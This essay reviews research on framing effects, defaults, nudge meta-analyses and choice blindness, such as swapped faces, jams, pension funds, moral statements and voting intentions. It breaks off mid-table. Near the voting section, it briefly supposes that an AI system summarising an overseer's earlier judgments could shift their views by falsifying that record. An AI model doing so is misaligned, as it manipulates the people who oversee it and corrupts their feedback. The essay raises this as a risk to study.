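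A more direct test would be to tell people that a coin toss had picked the wording, so they could learn nothing from it. The effect should then mostly disappear if hints are the cause, but survive if prospect theory is right. For now, the hint explanation seems strongest for simple descriptions such as survival rates, where it is clear what the listener might learn from the wording. It's less clear what a student should conclude about an imaginary disease from the word "saved".

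Someone who wants to steer a choice can use framing under either explanation. McKenzie and Sher's patient is right to take hints from the wording if a doctor chose it in the ordinary way, but not if a salesperson chose it for its effect. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a debate about whether shops should charge customers more for paying by credit card. Representatives of the credit-card industry wanted the difference called a cash discount, not a card surcharge, because customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. People who write instructions for labeling AI outputs also have to choose between descriptions.

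### Three reasons to keep a default

Suppose a woman starts a new job and her employer enrols her in a pension plan unless she objects. She might stay in it for three main reasons.

- Effort: leaving means finding a form and making a decision, and she can always do it next month.
- Implied recommendation: she assumes that the employer picked this option because it suits most people. This is another case of drawing a conclusion from how someone presents a choice.
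- Reference point: she thinks of the pension as something she already has, so leaving feels like a loss. If she had started outside the plan, she would have thought of her full pay as hers and the contributions as the loss.

An employee who stays in the default pension plan only because opting out takes effort may not have formed any opinion about pensions. If she stays because she takes the default as advice, she has formed an opinion, though by trusting her employer.

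The psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% chose to donate when that was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. Changing the answer took only a click, so effort can't explain much of the difference. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs.

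*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the effect was trivial or absent. People who have time to think about the options may rely less on the default as a hint. But a new employee has months to leave a pension plan, and many stay in it anyway, probably because they never get around to deciding.

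### Pensions and organ donors

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Their main result, as reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, was that 86% of new employees took part when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. The default also influenced how much people saved and where the money went. Many of those enrolled automatically kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked, although very few employees had chosen that combination under the old system.

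Automatic enrolment can change nearly everyone's status in the first year, but its long-run effect on savings is much smaller than these figures suggest. In 2024, the economists James Choi, David Laibson and several colleagues followed employees in nine retirement plans. They took into account that people change jobs, often withdraw their savings when they leave, and in some cases would have joined the plan later without the default. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by well under 1% of income.

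Something similar happened with organ donation. Countries that presume consent count almost all adults as potential donors, while the share is usually far lower in countries that ask people to sign up. But registration alone doesn't produce a transplant, because doctors in many countries still ask the family, who may take the registration less seriously if they know their relative never actively agreed. Hospitals also need staff and equipment to find donors in time. In 2024, the psychologist Mattea Dallacker and colleagues examined five countries that had switched to presumed consent, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, and found no resulting rise in donation from deceased donors.

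Johnson and Goldstein's experiment included a third group that had no default and had to choose. In that group, 79% chose to donate, almost the same as the 82% who donated when donation was the default. The default of donating therefore changed few decisions, and nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from the default of not donating. If an active choice is the fairest measure of what people want, only the default of not donating distorted it. Because a default can have a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other, its designer has less control than the gap suggests.

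### The dispute over average effects

Defaults are one kind of nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their costs much. Other nudges include reminders, simpler forms and letters telling people what their neighbours do. Researchers have argued for several years about how well nudges work on average.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was large (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), but the effect varied a great deal between studies, and some found none. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges of all kinds. They found an average d of 0.43, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

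Both averages come from the studies that researchers could find, which may not be typical of all the studies carried out. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a nudge that has no effect, using two groups of 50 people. By chance alone, about 25 teams will get a statistically significant result in the direction they hoped for. If journals publish only those 25, the average published effect will be a d of about 0.47. With groups of 5,000 people, the same selection would produce an average of only about 0.05, because chance differences between large groups are smaller. Publication bias therefore inflates average effects most in fields where most studies are small.

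Two groups of researchers soon tried to correct for this bias. Szászi and colleagues used a model that estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average effect accordingly. Their corrected average was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several such models and got 0.04. Both averages are close to zero, but Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within nearly every category, so some nudges may still work.

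Data Colada objected to all of these averages, corrected or not. A default on a pension form and a reminder to eat vegetables have too little in common for their mean effect to describe either one. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies were an important issue. The objection seems right. The average could be zero without Madrian and Shea's result being a fluke, and the next nudge could fail even if the average were 0.43. But the corrections show that the published literature is a poor guide to how often nudges succeed.

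There is a way to avoid publication bias without having to model it, which is to find a set of trials that includes the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. There were 126 trials covering 23 million people. They compared these with nudge trials from academic journals:

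| Trials | Average increase in take-up | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. A gain of 1.4 points means that the letter changed what about 14 in every thousand people did, which is still useful to an agency that only has to rewrite a letter that goes to a million people. The figure mainly describes letters and other messages, however, because government units seldom get to change a default.

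*Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes how nudges produce inconsistent results across trials and how their effects shrink when governments or companies adopt them widely. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them effectively mitigate climate change (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*).

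The disease problem has held up much better. A 2018 analysis that corrected the published framing experiments for publication bias estimated an effect of d = 0.52 and found no sign that the bias had inflated it. Many Labs, which included every sample regardless of its result, found an effect of about the same size. The contrast probably has a lot to do with what the studies measure. Changing someone's answer to an unfamiliar written question is far easier than getting them to save energy or attend an appointment, which also depends on habits, money and time.

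### Do people stand by the choice afterwards?

In most of these experiments, each person sees only one wording or one default. Researchers compare the groups and conclude that some people would have chosen differently under the other version, but they can't tell which people. They also don't usually ask whether people approve of their choices on reflection. It is therefore well established that the wording of the disease problem and some defaults change what people choose, but there is much less evidence about whether people endorse those choices.

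The limited evidence suggests that the effect of framing on an answer often doesn't carry over to related matters. Rachev and colleagues found no connection between the framing effect and how well people said they followed pandemic safety rules. That isn't very surprising, since a single question about an imaginary disease gave people no particular reason to change their behavior. A 2021 meta-analysis of how people respond to descriptions of food is more informative. It found that wording that stressed gains over losses had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05).

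Tversky and Kahneman believed that people would want their preferences not to depend on wording, and they had one good example of people abandoning a framed choice. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most students, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is better whether they win or lose. When another 86 students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. So people recognise this mistake as soon as someone shows it to them, and they never endorsed the preference that led to it.

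The disease problem is harder to resolve, because comparing the two versions doesn't show which answer to give up. Gaines retells Kahneman's story about Tversky trying the problem on public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned how the two wordings had divided them. Their reaction suggests that they thought something had gone wrong, but it doesn't show what they would have chosen next.

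Other people seem untroubled. McKenzie and colleagues cite recent findings that participants often don't think it unreasonable to respond differently to different wordings. Hearing arguments for and against description invariance did little to change their views. Like the gamblers who refused to change their answers after hearing about the money pump, these people could see the inconsistency and accepted it.

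Disclosure is a better test for defaults, because it tells people about the influence and lets them undo it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosing the intent among the features a designer can change, and raises the question of whether making a default more legitimate also makes it weaker. George Loewenstein and several colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in 2015. People filled in an imaginary advance directive, a document that records what treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with a default, and the researchers told people about it either before they chose or afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The default still had an effect in both cases.

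An overseer who knows about a default may therefore follow it anyway, which matters for any plan to protect people's judgment by disclosing how options are presented. But the experiment doesn't show why people kept their answers. Some may have decided on reflection that the default was right for them. Others may have had no firm opinion about end-of-life care, and so no reason to change a box that was already ticked.

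## What happens when people are handed the option they rejected?

Unlike most experiments on wording and defaults, choice blindness experiments can show how individuals respond, because the experimenter watches each person choose and then secretly swaps the result. The experimenter can then compare what the person says next with their original choice.

### The card trick

Johansson and colleagues recruited 120 people, some of them students, for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. With three of the pairs, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the experimenter made a swap:

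1. The experimenter held up two photographs. Behind each one was a hidden card showing the other face.
2. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the real choice with a sleeve. This took about two seconds.
4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

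For comparison, participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. Depending on the participant, they had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair. The swapped pairs came from two sets of faces, which other people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. One set averaged 5.7 and the other 3.4.

Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. People objected to 46 of the swaps (13%) on the spot, where an objection included any suggestion that something had gone wrong with the choice. Even among people who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces, no more than 27% of the swaps drew an immediate objection.

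An interviewer then asked people what they had thought of the experiment, whether anything had seemed odd, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the photographs. Finally, the interviewer explained the trick. Anyone who said they had noticed it could then go through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Counting all these later reports, including doubtful ones, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps across the whole experiment. If the interview had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added only one detection. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent paper to dispute that everyone else really noticed nothing.

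The interviewer described a similar experiment to the participants who had not reported a swap and asked whether they would notice one. 84% said they would.

Unlimited viewing time raised the detection rate, but the similarity of the two faces did not affect it. This makes it hard to argue that people simply mistook one woman for the other.

### Why researchers discard some of the trials

Someone who catches one swap looks out for the next, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated the detection rate excluding all trials after each person's first detection.

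Suppose ten people see three swaps each, and two of them catch all three while the rest catch none. Together they catch 6 of the 30 swaps, or 20%. Discarding the four swaps that came after a first detection leaves 2 of 26, or about 8%. The lower figure is better if those two people caught the later swaps only because the first one had put them on guard. If they would have caught every swap anyway, 20% is right and 8% understates how often people notice.

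Detection rates in this research usually count swaps, not people, so a rate can be low even when many people noticed a swap. In an earlier version on a computer, 22 people saw five swaps each. The correction reduced the detection rate from 32% to 20%, yet 13 of the 22 caught at least one swap.

Missing a swap also doesn't show that a person's preference has changed. She may have had a real preference for one face, remembered it poorly, and assumed that the card in her hand was the right one, as it nearly always would be. If she saw the two faces side by side again, she might well pick the same one. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about why people missed the swaps, but they pointed out that it would be odd to choose a face for its looks and not remember the features the choice was based on.

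### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People who missed a swap then had to explain a choice they hadn't made. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, scored all of them from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of swapped choices and real ones. The averages were all between 3 and 4, so both kinds of explanation were moderately emotional, detailed and certain. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the explanations.

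Some people confabulated, meaning they sincerely gave reasons that could not have been their real ones. In the clearest cases, they cited a feature that only the swapped face had, as when someone who picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. The man who praised the earrings did the same. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as saying that a solemn-looking woman had won them over with her smile, so some of their first impression had evidently survived the swap. Many reasons, such as a nice face, could apply to either woman.

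In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked more closely for differences between people's explanations of real and swapped choices. They collected new explanations from 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Half of the explanations were short, averaging about 20 words. For the other half, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else the person had thought of, which raised the average to about 97. The researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones to compare.

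The researchers counted pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, changes of tense and hedges such as "I think". They also counted words like "I" and "me", because liars tend to use fewer of them. Almost none of these counts differed between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. In the longer explanations, people talking about real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither was large enough to be convincing given how many comparisons the researchers had made. The same counts showed more than twenty differences between men and women, so the method could find differences where they existed.

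Failing to find a difference between people's explanations of real and swapped choices is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. About half of what people said wasn't strictly about the choice, and general remarks about nice eyes would look the same after a swap even if people knew their real reasons.

### What the reasons show about introspection

The title of the 2006 article refers to a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and that, when asked for reasons, people work out a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

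*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes two of their experiments. In one, people watched a film while builders made a lot of noise outside, and said afterwards that the noise had spoiled it. But they rated the film as highly as people who had watched it without the noise. In the other, people chose between identical pairs of tights laid out in a row and tended to prefer the ones on the right, but explained that the quality or the knitting was better.

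Critics found Nisbett and Wilson's results hard to interpret because they showed that people in general were wrong about what had influenced them, but not that any particular person was. Handing people the option they rejected avoids this problem. If a man says he chose a woman for her earrings, and the woman he actually chose wasn't wearing them, he cannot be reporting why he chose her.

The experiments show that people can give fluent, confident reasons for a choice they never made, and that neither they nor a listener can easily tell that they didn't make it. An overseer's convincing explanation of a preference label is therefore weak evidence that the label records what she originally thought. Johansson and colleagues go further and suggest that confabulation is the norm, so that people invent their reasons even for choices they really made. The experiments don't establish this, because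 someone who knows exactly why she chose a face might still, if asked about her choice while holding the wrong photograph, describe what is attractive about the face in front of her.

### Jam, tea and pension funds

Faces are hard to describe and perhaps unusually easy to confuse in memory, so researchers tried other kinds of choice. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. For each shopper, they swapped either the jam or the tea.

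Each jar was two jars glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a different jam in each half. After a shopper tasted from a jar, an experimenter closed it and turned it over while putting it back. When the shopper tasted from the preferred jar again to explain the choice, they got the jam they had rejected.

Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps for both products. By the broadest measure, which included anyone who said only that the second taste was stronger or sweeter than the first, they detected about a third. Unlike with faces, shoppers caught more swaps when the products differed more, but they still detected fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice afterwards as shoppers who had been given what they chose.

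Half the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose. Hall and colleagues expected this to make them more attentive, but it made no difference for jam, and for tea the detection rate was 20% with the gift and 46% without. The researchers think shoppers without a gift probably claimed to have noticed more than they had. Alternatively, people may be reluctant to complain to someone who is giving them a present. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report swaps more often when the experimenter seems unreliable, which suggests that politeness plays some part.

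McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied choices about pensions, which matter more than jam. They asked people in Ireland to divide an imaginary pension between three to six funds, and got usable results from 98 of them. Participants did this five times, using brochures from different fictional companies, and took nearly five minutes each time. An experimenter typed each portfolio into a computer and showed it on a screen for the participant to explain. In the second round, the experimenter replaced one fund with a similar one. In the fourth, the replacement was much more or less risky than the original.

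Participants caught 24.5% of the similar replacements. The experiment ended for anyone who caught one, so only the others reached the riskier replacement, and 33.8% of them noticed it. If everyone who caught the similar replacement would also have caught the riskier one, the detection rate for the riskier one rises to 50%. The overall rate for both replacements is therefore between 28.5% and 37.2%.

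People explained the replaced funds quite differently from the replaced faces. McLaughlin and Somerville recorded 115 explanations from people who missed a replacement. In 62% of these, people described the fund they had originally chosen. Only 20% contained confabulation, such as praise for the boom in Asia from someone who had picked American and European bonds. The remaining 18% were vague, irrelevant or missing. Most of these people seem to have known what they wanted but not read the screen closely. Such inattention is a risk when signing forms, but it is poor evidence that their preferences were easy to change.

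### Moral views on a self-altering survey

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that people don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive. According to Strandberg, they thought moral decisions would be a more convincing test. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran such a test in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated issues in the Swedish news at the time, including prostitution, illegal immigration and Israel's conflict with Hamas.

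Some statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over opposite statements. When people folded that page behind the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue on the back and was pulled off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were the same, but the opposite statements were now showing. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

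People then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and discussed their ratings. The experimenter summed up each rating to prevent misunderstandings, asking, for example, "so you do agree that" surveillance should be permitted. People still accepted about half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Those who objected nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

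Hall and colleagues excluded cases where someone had chosen the middle of the scale, because reversing the statement would not have changed their position. Accepted reversals moved people's stated positions by 4.4 points on average. People less often accepted reversals of strong opinions, but they still accepted 31% of them when they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

To find out whether people meant what they said, three raters who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the discussions and judged where each speaker stood on the same 9-point scale. Their judgments closely tracked the reversed ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and people who appeared to hold a stronger opinion argued for it more strongly. Fifty-three percent of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough for all three raters to agree.

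This is much better evidence than the pension experiment that people can adopt an altered answer as their own. Someone who argues aloud for government surveillance is unlikely to be doing so just because they didn't read the page. But the 4.4 points measure how far the experimenters moved the answers, and the participants didn't rate the statements again afterwards, so their views may have changed much less than their arguments did.

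### Voting intentions before an election

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did ask people the same question before and after. They approached voters in Malmö and Lund in the last weeks of the 2010 Swedish general election, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Their results cover 113 people whose answers they altered and 47 whose answers they left alone.

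1. The voter marked a voting intention on a 100 mm line. One end meant certain support for the left and the other certain support for the right.
2. The voter rated 12 policies that divided the coalitions, such as a higher petrol tax. Meanwhile, the experimenter watched and filled in a matching set of answers that favoured the other side.
3. The experimenter took the form back and pressed a notebook onto it. The false answers were hidden underneath with glue on the back, so they stuck over the real ones.
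4. The voter explained some of the answers and could correct any that looked wrong.
5. The experimenter laid a red and blue transparent sheet over the form, and together they counted how many answers favoured each coalition.
6. The voter explained the total and marked a voting intention again.

On average, the experimenter altered about seven of each voter's 12 answers, moving each by 36 mm on a 100 mm scale, and the voter discussed four of these. Voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. After these corrections, 92% of the voters had a total that contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. Only one person suspected the experimenter of changing anything.

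The detection rates from these experiments are as follows:

| What the experimenter swapped | People | Objected at once | Detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three faces out of 15 | 118 | 13% | at most 26% |
| A jam or a tea | 180 | 14% | 32–33% |
| One pension fund, up to twice | 98 | 25% | 28.5–37.2% |
| Two moral principles | 81 | 34% | 44% |
| Two current moral issues | 79 | 49% | 50% |
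| About seven policy answers | 113 | 22% | 22% |

These rates are calculated per swap and would look less dramatic per person. In the election study, for instance, 53% of the voters corrected at least one answer. The rates also don't show that people hold their political views less firmly than their moral ones, because the experiments altered answers by different amounts and in different ways.

When voters marked their intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition that the false total favoured. In the group with unaltered answers, it moved 1.7 mm. The shift varied a great deal from person to person. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to supporting one.

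The article's headline figure is that 48% of voters were willing to consider changing sides. This includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the trick, so the trick didn't make them undecided. About 35% moved into a different category, which is still a lot for a conversation on the street in the last weeks of a campaign.

A voter who changed her mind may have been reasoning sensibly. The form she believed she had filled in showed her agreeing with the other side on most of the main issues, which would have been a good reason to reconsider if it were true. The experimenters influenced her by falsifying the record of her opinions, without offering any arguments about petrol tax or the other issues. An AI system that stores and summarises an overseer's earlier judgments could do the same.

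Later studies suggest that the effect on voting intentions is less dependable than people's failure to object. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used political statements in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote. Strandberg describes two American experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which people compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits. The researchers moved participants' most one-sided ratings towards the middle. In the in-person experiment, participants corrected only 12% of the altered ratings, and nearly all of them explained why they were so open-minded. One Trump supporter said he liked to think of himself as a little moderate. But participants' ratings of each candidate's overall competence were no different from those of people whose answers had not been altered. An online experiment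 with 498 people also found no difference between the groups in how much they favoured each candidate.

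## Do people fail to notice the swap, or fail to object?

Someone in a choice blindness experiment who accepts a swap without comment may have noticed it and kept quiet, though researchers usually conclude that she didn't notice. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this possibility in 2006, and psychologists now call it covert detection. It matters for what the experiments show about preferences, because someone who silently notices a swap still knows what she chose.

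### Two experiments with a surprise memory test

Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to look for covert detection. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. They had to explain 16 of their choices, and in eight of those 16 trials the computer swapped the photographs:

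1. Two photographs appeared for three seconds, and the participant chose one by pressing a key.
2. The participant rated how beautiful the chosen photograph was and how sure they were of the choice.
3. A single photograph, either the chosen one or the rejected one, appeared for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupil.
4. The participant explained the choice aloud.

Nobody told the participants about the swaps or asked them to look out for mistakes. If they objected during the trial, or clearly described the original photograph, the researchers counted this as a concurrent report.

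After the last trial, the participants said whether they had noticed anything special, and the researchers then told them about the swaps. Next came an unannounced memory test, in which the participants saw a sheet with all 30 pairs in a new order and marked the ones they thought the computer had swapped. Each swap they marked correctly counted as a retrospective report.

The second experiment was similar but used 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like much of the earlier research.

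| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Reported at once or marked later | 92% | 72% |
| Unreported swaps marked later | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Reported swaps marked later | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

Across both experiments, people later marked 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or about two-thirds. (The 206 leave out a few trials in which the participant's comment was too vague to classify.)

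### Why people kept quiet

In the photograph experiment, eight people reported every swap, 23 reported some and ten reported none. Nine of the ten who never objected said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Of the 13 people who objected to only some swaps and explained why they stayed silent about others, 11 thought they had pressed the wrong key and seven thought the computer had gone wrong. At the sixth swap, one participant said they were very sure this time, having only suspected earlier swaps.

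Another participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for choosing the photograph. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped photographs. They knew they had chosen something else, so they weren't confabulating, though a listener might not have been able to tell.

Every participant claimed to have noticed the swaps once the researchers had explained them, but people may not like to admit that a trick worked on them. Their answers to the earlier, open question are better evidence. Thirty of the 41 described the swaps before anyone had told them about them. Only four didn't mention them, and three of those four had already objected during the experiment. (The other seven gave no recorded answer.)

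In the 2005 card-trick experiment, asking participants whether anything had seemed odd produced only one extra detection. It may have been much rarer there for people to notice the swap and say nothing. Or people may find it harder to accuse an experimenter of a trick than to mention a fault in software.

### How many of the silent swaps did people notice?

Grassi and colleagues describe their evidence for covert detection as conclusive and say it casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. The evidence is strong for photographs but much weaker for faces. Of the 135 unreported swaps that people marked later, 115 came from the photograph experiment.

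Guessing accounts for some of the correct marks. In the face experiment, people marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs by mistake. At that rate, they would have marked about six of the 68 unreported swaps by guessing, but they marked 20. With photographs, guessing would account for about five of 138.

Forgetting has the opposite effect. People later marked only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to aloud, so the memory test missed nearly half of the swaps that they had definitely noticed. A rough calculation can correct for both problems. Let n be the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, h the share of noticed swaps that they mark later, and f the share of other pairs that they mark by mistake. Then:

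share marked = n × h + (1 − n) × f

n = (share marked − f) / (h − f)

Faces: (0.294 − 0.087) / (0.527 − 0.087) ≈ 0.47

Photographs: (0.833 − 0.033) / (0.865 − 0.033) ≈ 0.96

By this estimate, people noticed about half of the face swaps they let pass and nearly all of the photograph swaps. The calculation assumes that people remember a swap equally well whether or not they objected to it, and the figure for faces comes from only 68 trials.

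It also can't correct for people working out the answer afterwards. Someone looking at the sheet might remember explaining a photograph of a harbour, see that she prefers the mountain next to it, and conclude that the computer must have switched the two. She would then mark the pair correctly without having noticed the swap at the time. This is easier with distinctive photographs than with unfamiliar faces, so it may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

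The eight swaps also gave people many chances to become suspicious. With photographs, the odds that someone would object rose by about 90% with each further swap. Someone who catches the fifth swap may reinterpret a vague doubt about the first. Only ten of the 41 participants objected to the first photograph swap at the time, but 31 marked it later. Some of those who marked it only later had probably noticed it silently, while others may have worked it out in hindsight.

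Another approach is to remove people's reasons for keeping quiet. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and the computer made eight swaps. Half did an ordinary choice blindness task and missed 58% of the swaps. The other half knew there would be swaps and were instructed to catch them, but still missed 24%.

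People trying to catch swaps have no obvious reason to hide the ones they find, so they probably didn't notice most of that 24%. The instructions should have made them look harder, so people in the ordinary task probably failed to notice at least as many. If so, at least 24 of the 58 percentage points, or about two-fifths of the misses, were swaps people didn't notice. In the remaining cases, people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, or missed it because they weren't paying attention. This is consistent with the estimate that people noticed about half of the unreported face swaps in the memory-test experiment.

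### What pupils can and can't show

People's pupils widen when something surprises them, but also when they are thinking hard. Grassi and colleagues found in both of their experiments that pupils were wider on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, whether or not the person objected. A simple rule based on pupil size correctly classified trials as swapped or unswapped 65% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces, but it could not predict which swaps people would report.

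The researchers interpret the wider pupils as surprise that people kept to themselves. But in the face experiment, pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor marked later. These people may have noticed the swap and forgotten it, or their pupils may have widened without their being aware of a mismatch. Pupil size alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the photograph experiment doesn't help because it had usable pupil measurements for only 16 such trials.

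An earlier experiment, described in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), used the same kind of measurement to defend choice blindness. In it, 76 people each made 36 choices between faces, eight of which the computer swapped. They explained each choice by picking one of six facial features, or a seventh option saying they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they detected a swap, they answered faster, looked at the face for less time, and had wider pupils than when they missed one. Pärnamets argued that these differences help to rule out the idea that people notice the swaps and play along, because if they always noticed, their eyes should behave in much the same way whether or not they objected.

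That is a good argument against the claim that people notice every swap, but not against the claim that they silently notice many of them. Researchers also describe the pupil results for unreported swaps differently. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Pärnamets and several co-authors found wider pupils on unreported swaps than on ordinary trials, and attributed this to mental effort without awareness. Vogel cites the same paper as finding very little difference between the two. If pupils do widen by an intermediate amount on unreported swaps, people may notice some of these swaps and miss others, or they may react weakly and unconsciously to all of them. The study had no memory test that could help distinguish these possibilities.

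Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people during a choice blindness task. When they detected a swap, areas that monitor rewards and areas involved in reasoning became more active. When they failed to detect one, no area became more active, and several became less active. Vogel therefore links the brain's response to the swaps that people reported, whereas Grassi and colleagues cite this research as evidence that swaps trigger a surprise response. The scans are mild evidence that many unreported swaps went unnoticed, although brain scans can easily miss a weak response.

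### Forgetting and politeness

People might accept a false answer because they have forgotten their real one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested this in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. The participants then saw their ratings again and wrote reasons for ten of them. The researchers had changed three of those ten ratings by three points, and participants detected 40.5% of the changes. After filling in personality questionnaires, the participants learned that some ratings had been false and tried to recall the originals.

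Participants recalled their original rating exactly for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of the changes they had detected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave the false rating as their own for only about 3% of the changes. If answers within one point count as correct, they recalled the original about 85% of the time.

People can let a false rating pass and still give something close to their real one minutes later, which makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for most of the misses. Noticing the swap but not reporting it would explain this result well. But the same result could come from someone who never compared the number on the screen with her memory, or who rated the face afresh and arrived at a similar number because her opinion hadn't changed. Sagana and colleagues included a questionnaire to find people who had noticed silently, but left the answers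 out of their results because it confused so many participants.

People may also stay silent out of politeness. In *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), Remington, White and colleagues compared 16 autistic adults, whom they expected to be less susceptible to social pressure, with 21 non-autistic adults. Both groups showed choice blindness at equivalent rates, and the researchers concluded that social pressure doesn't influence it. With groups this small, however, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Vogel lists several other studies in which people who missed swaps were no more compliant or eager to make a good impression than people who caught them.

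These findings are evidence against politeness as the main reason for silence, but much weaker evidence against covert detection. Most participants who stayed silent in the photograph experiment did so because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the wrong photographs were part of the task, not out of politeness. An autistic participant could just as easily think the same.

### The researcher who couldn't fix the computer

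People who blame themselves for a mismatch assume that the experimenter knows what he is doing. Marchant and colleagues tested what happens when people have reason to doubt this. Their article is a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the study plan in advance.

In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which swapped the faces in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of 15 trials. The students explained each choice by clicking on a feature, such as the eyes or mouth, or on a button that read "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, all but a control group saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills for this kind of error. In both cases the experiment was running again after three minutes.

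| Share of people who reported the swap | Trial 7 (before the error) | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
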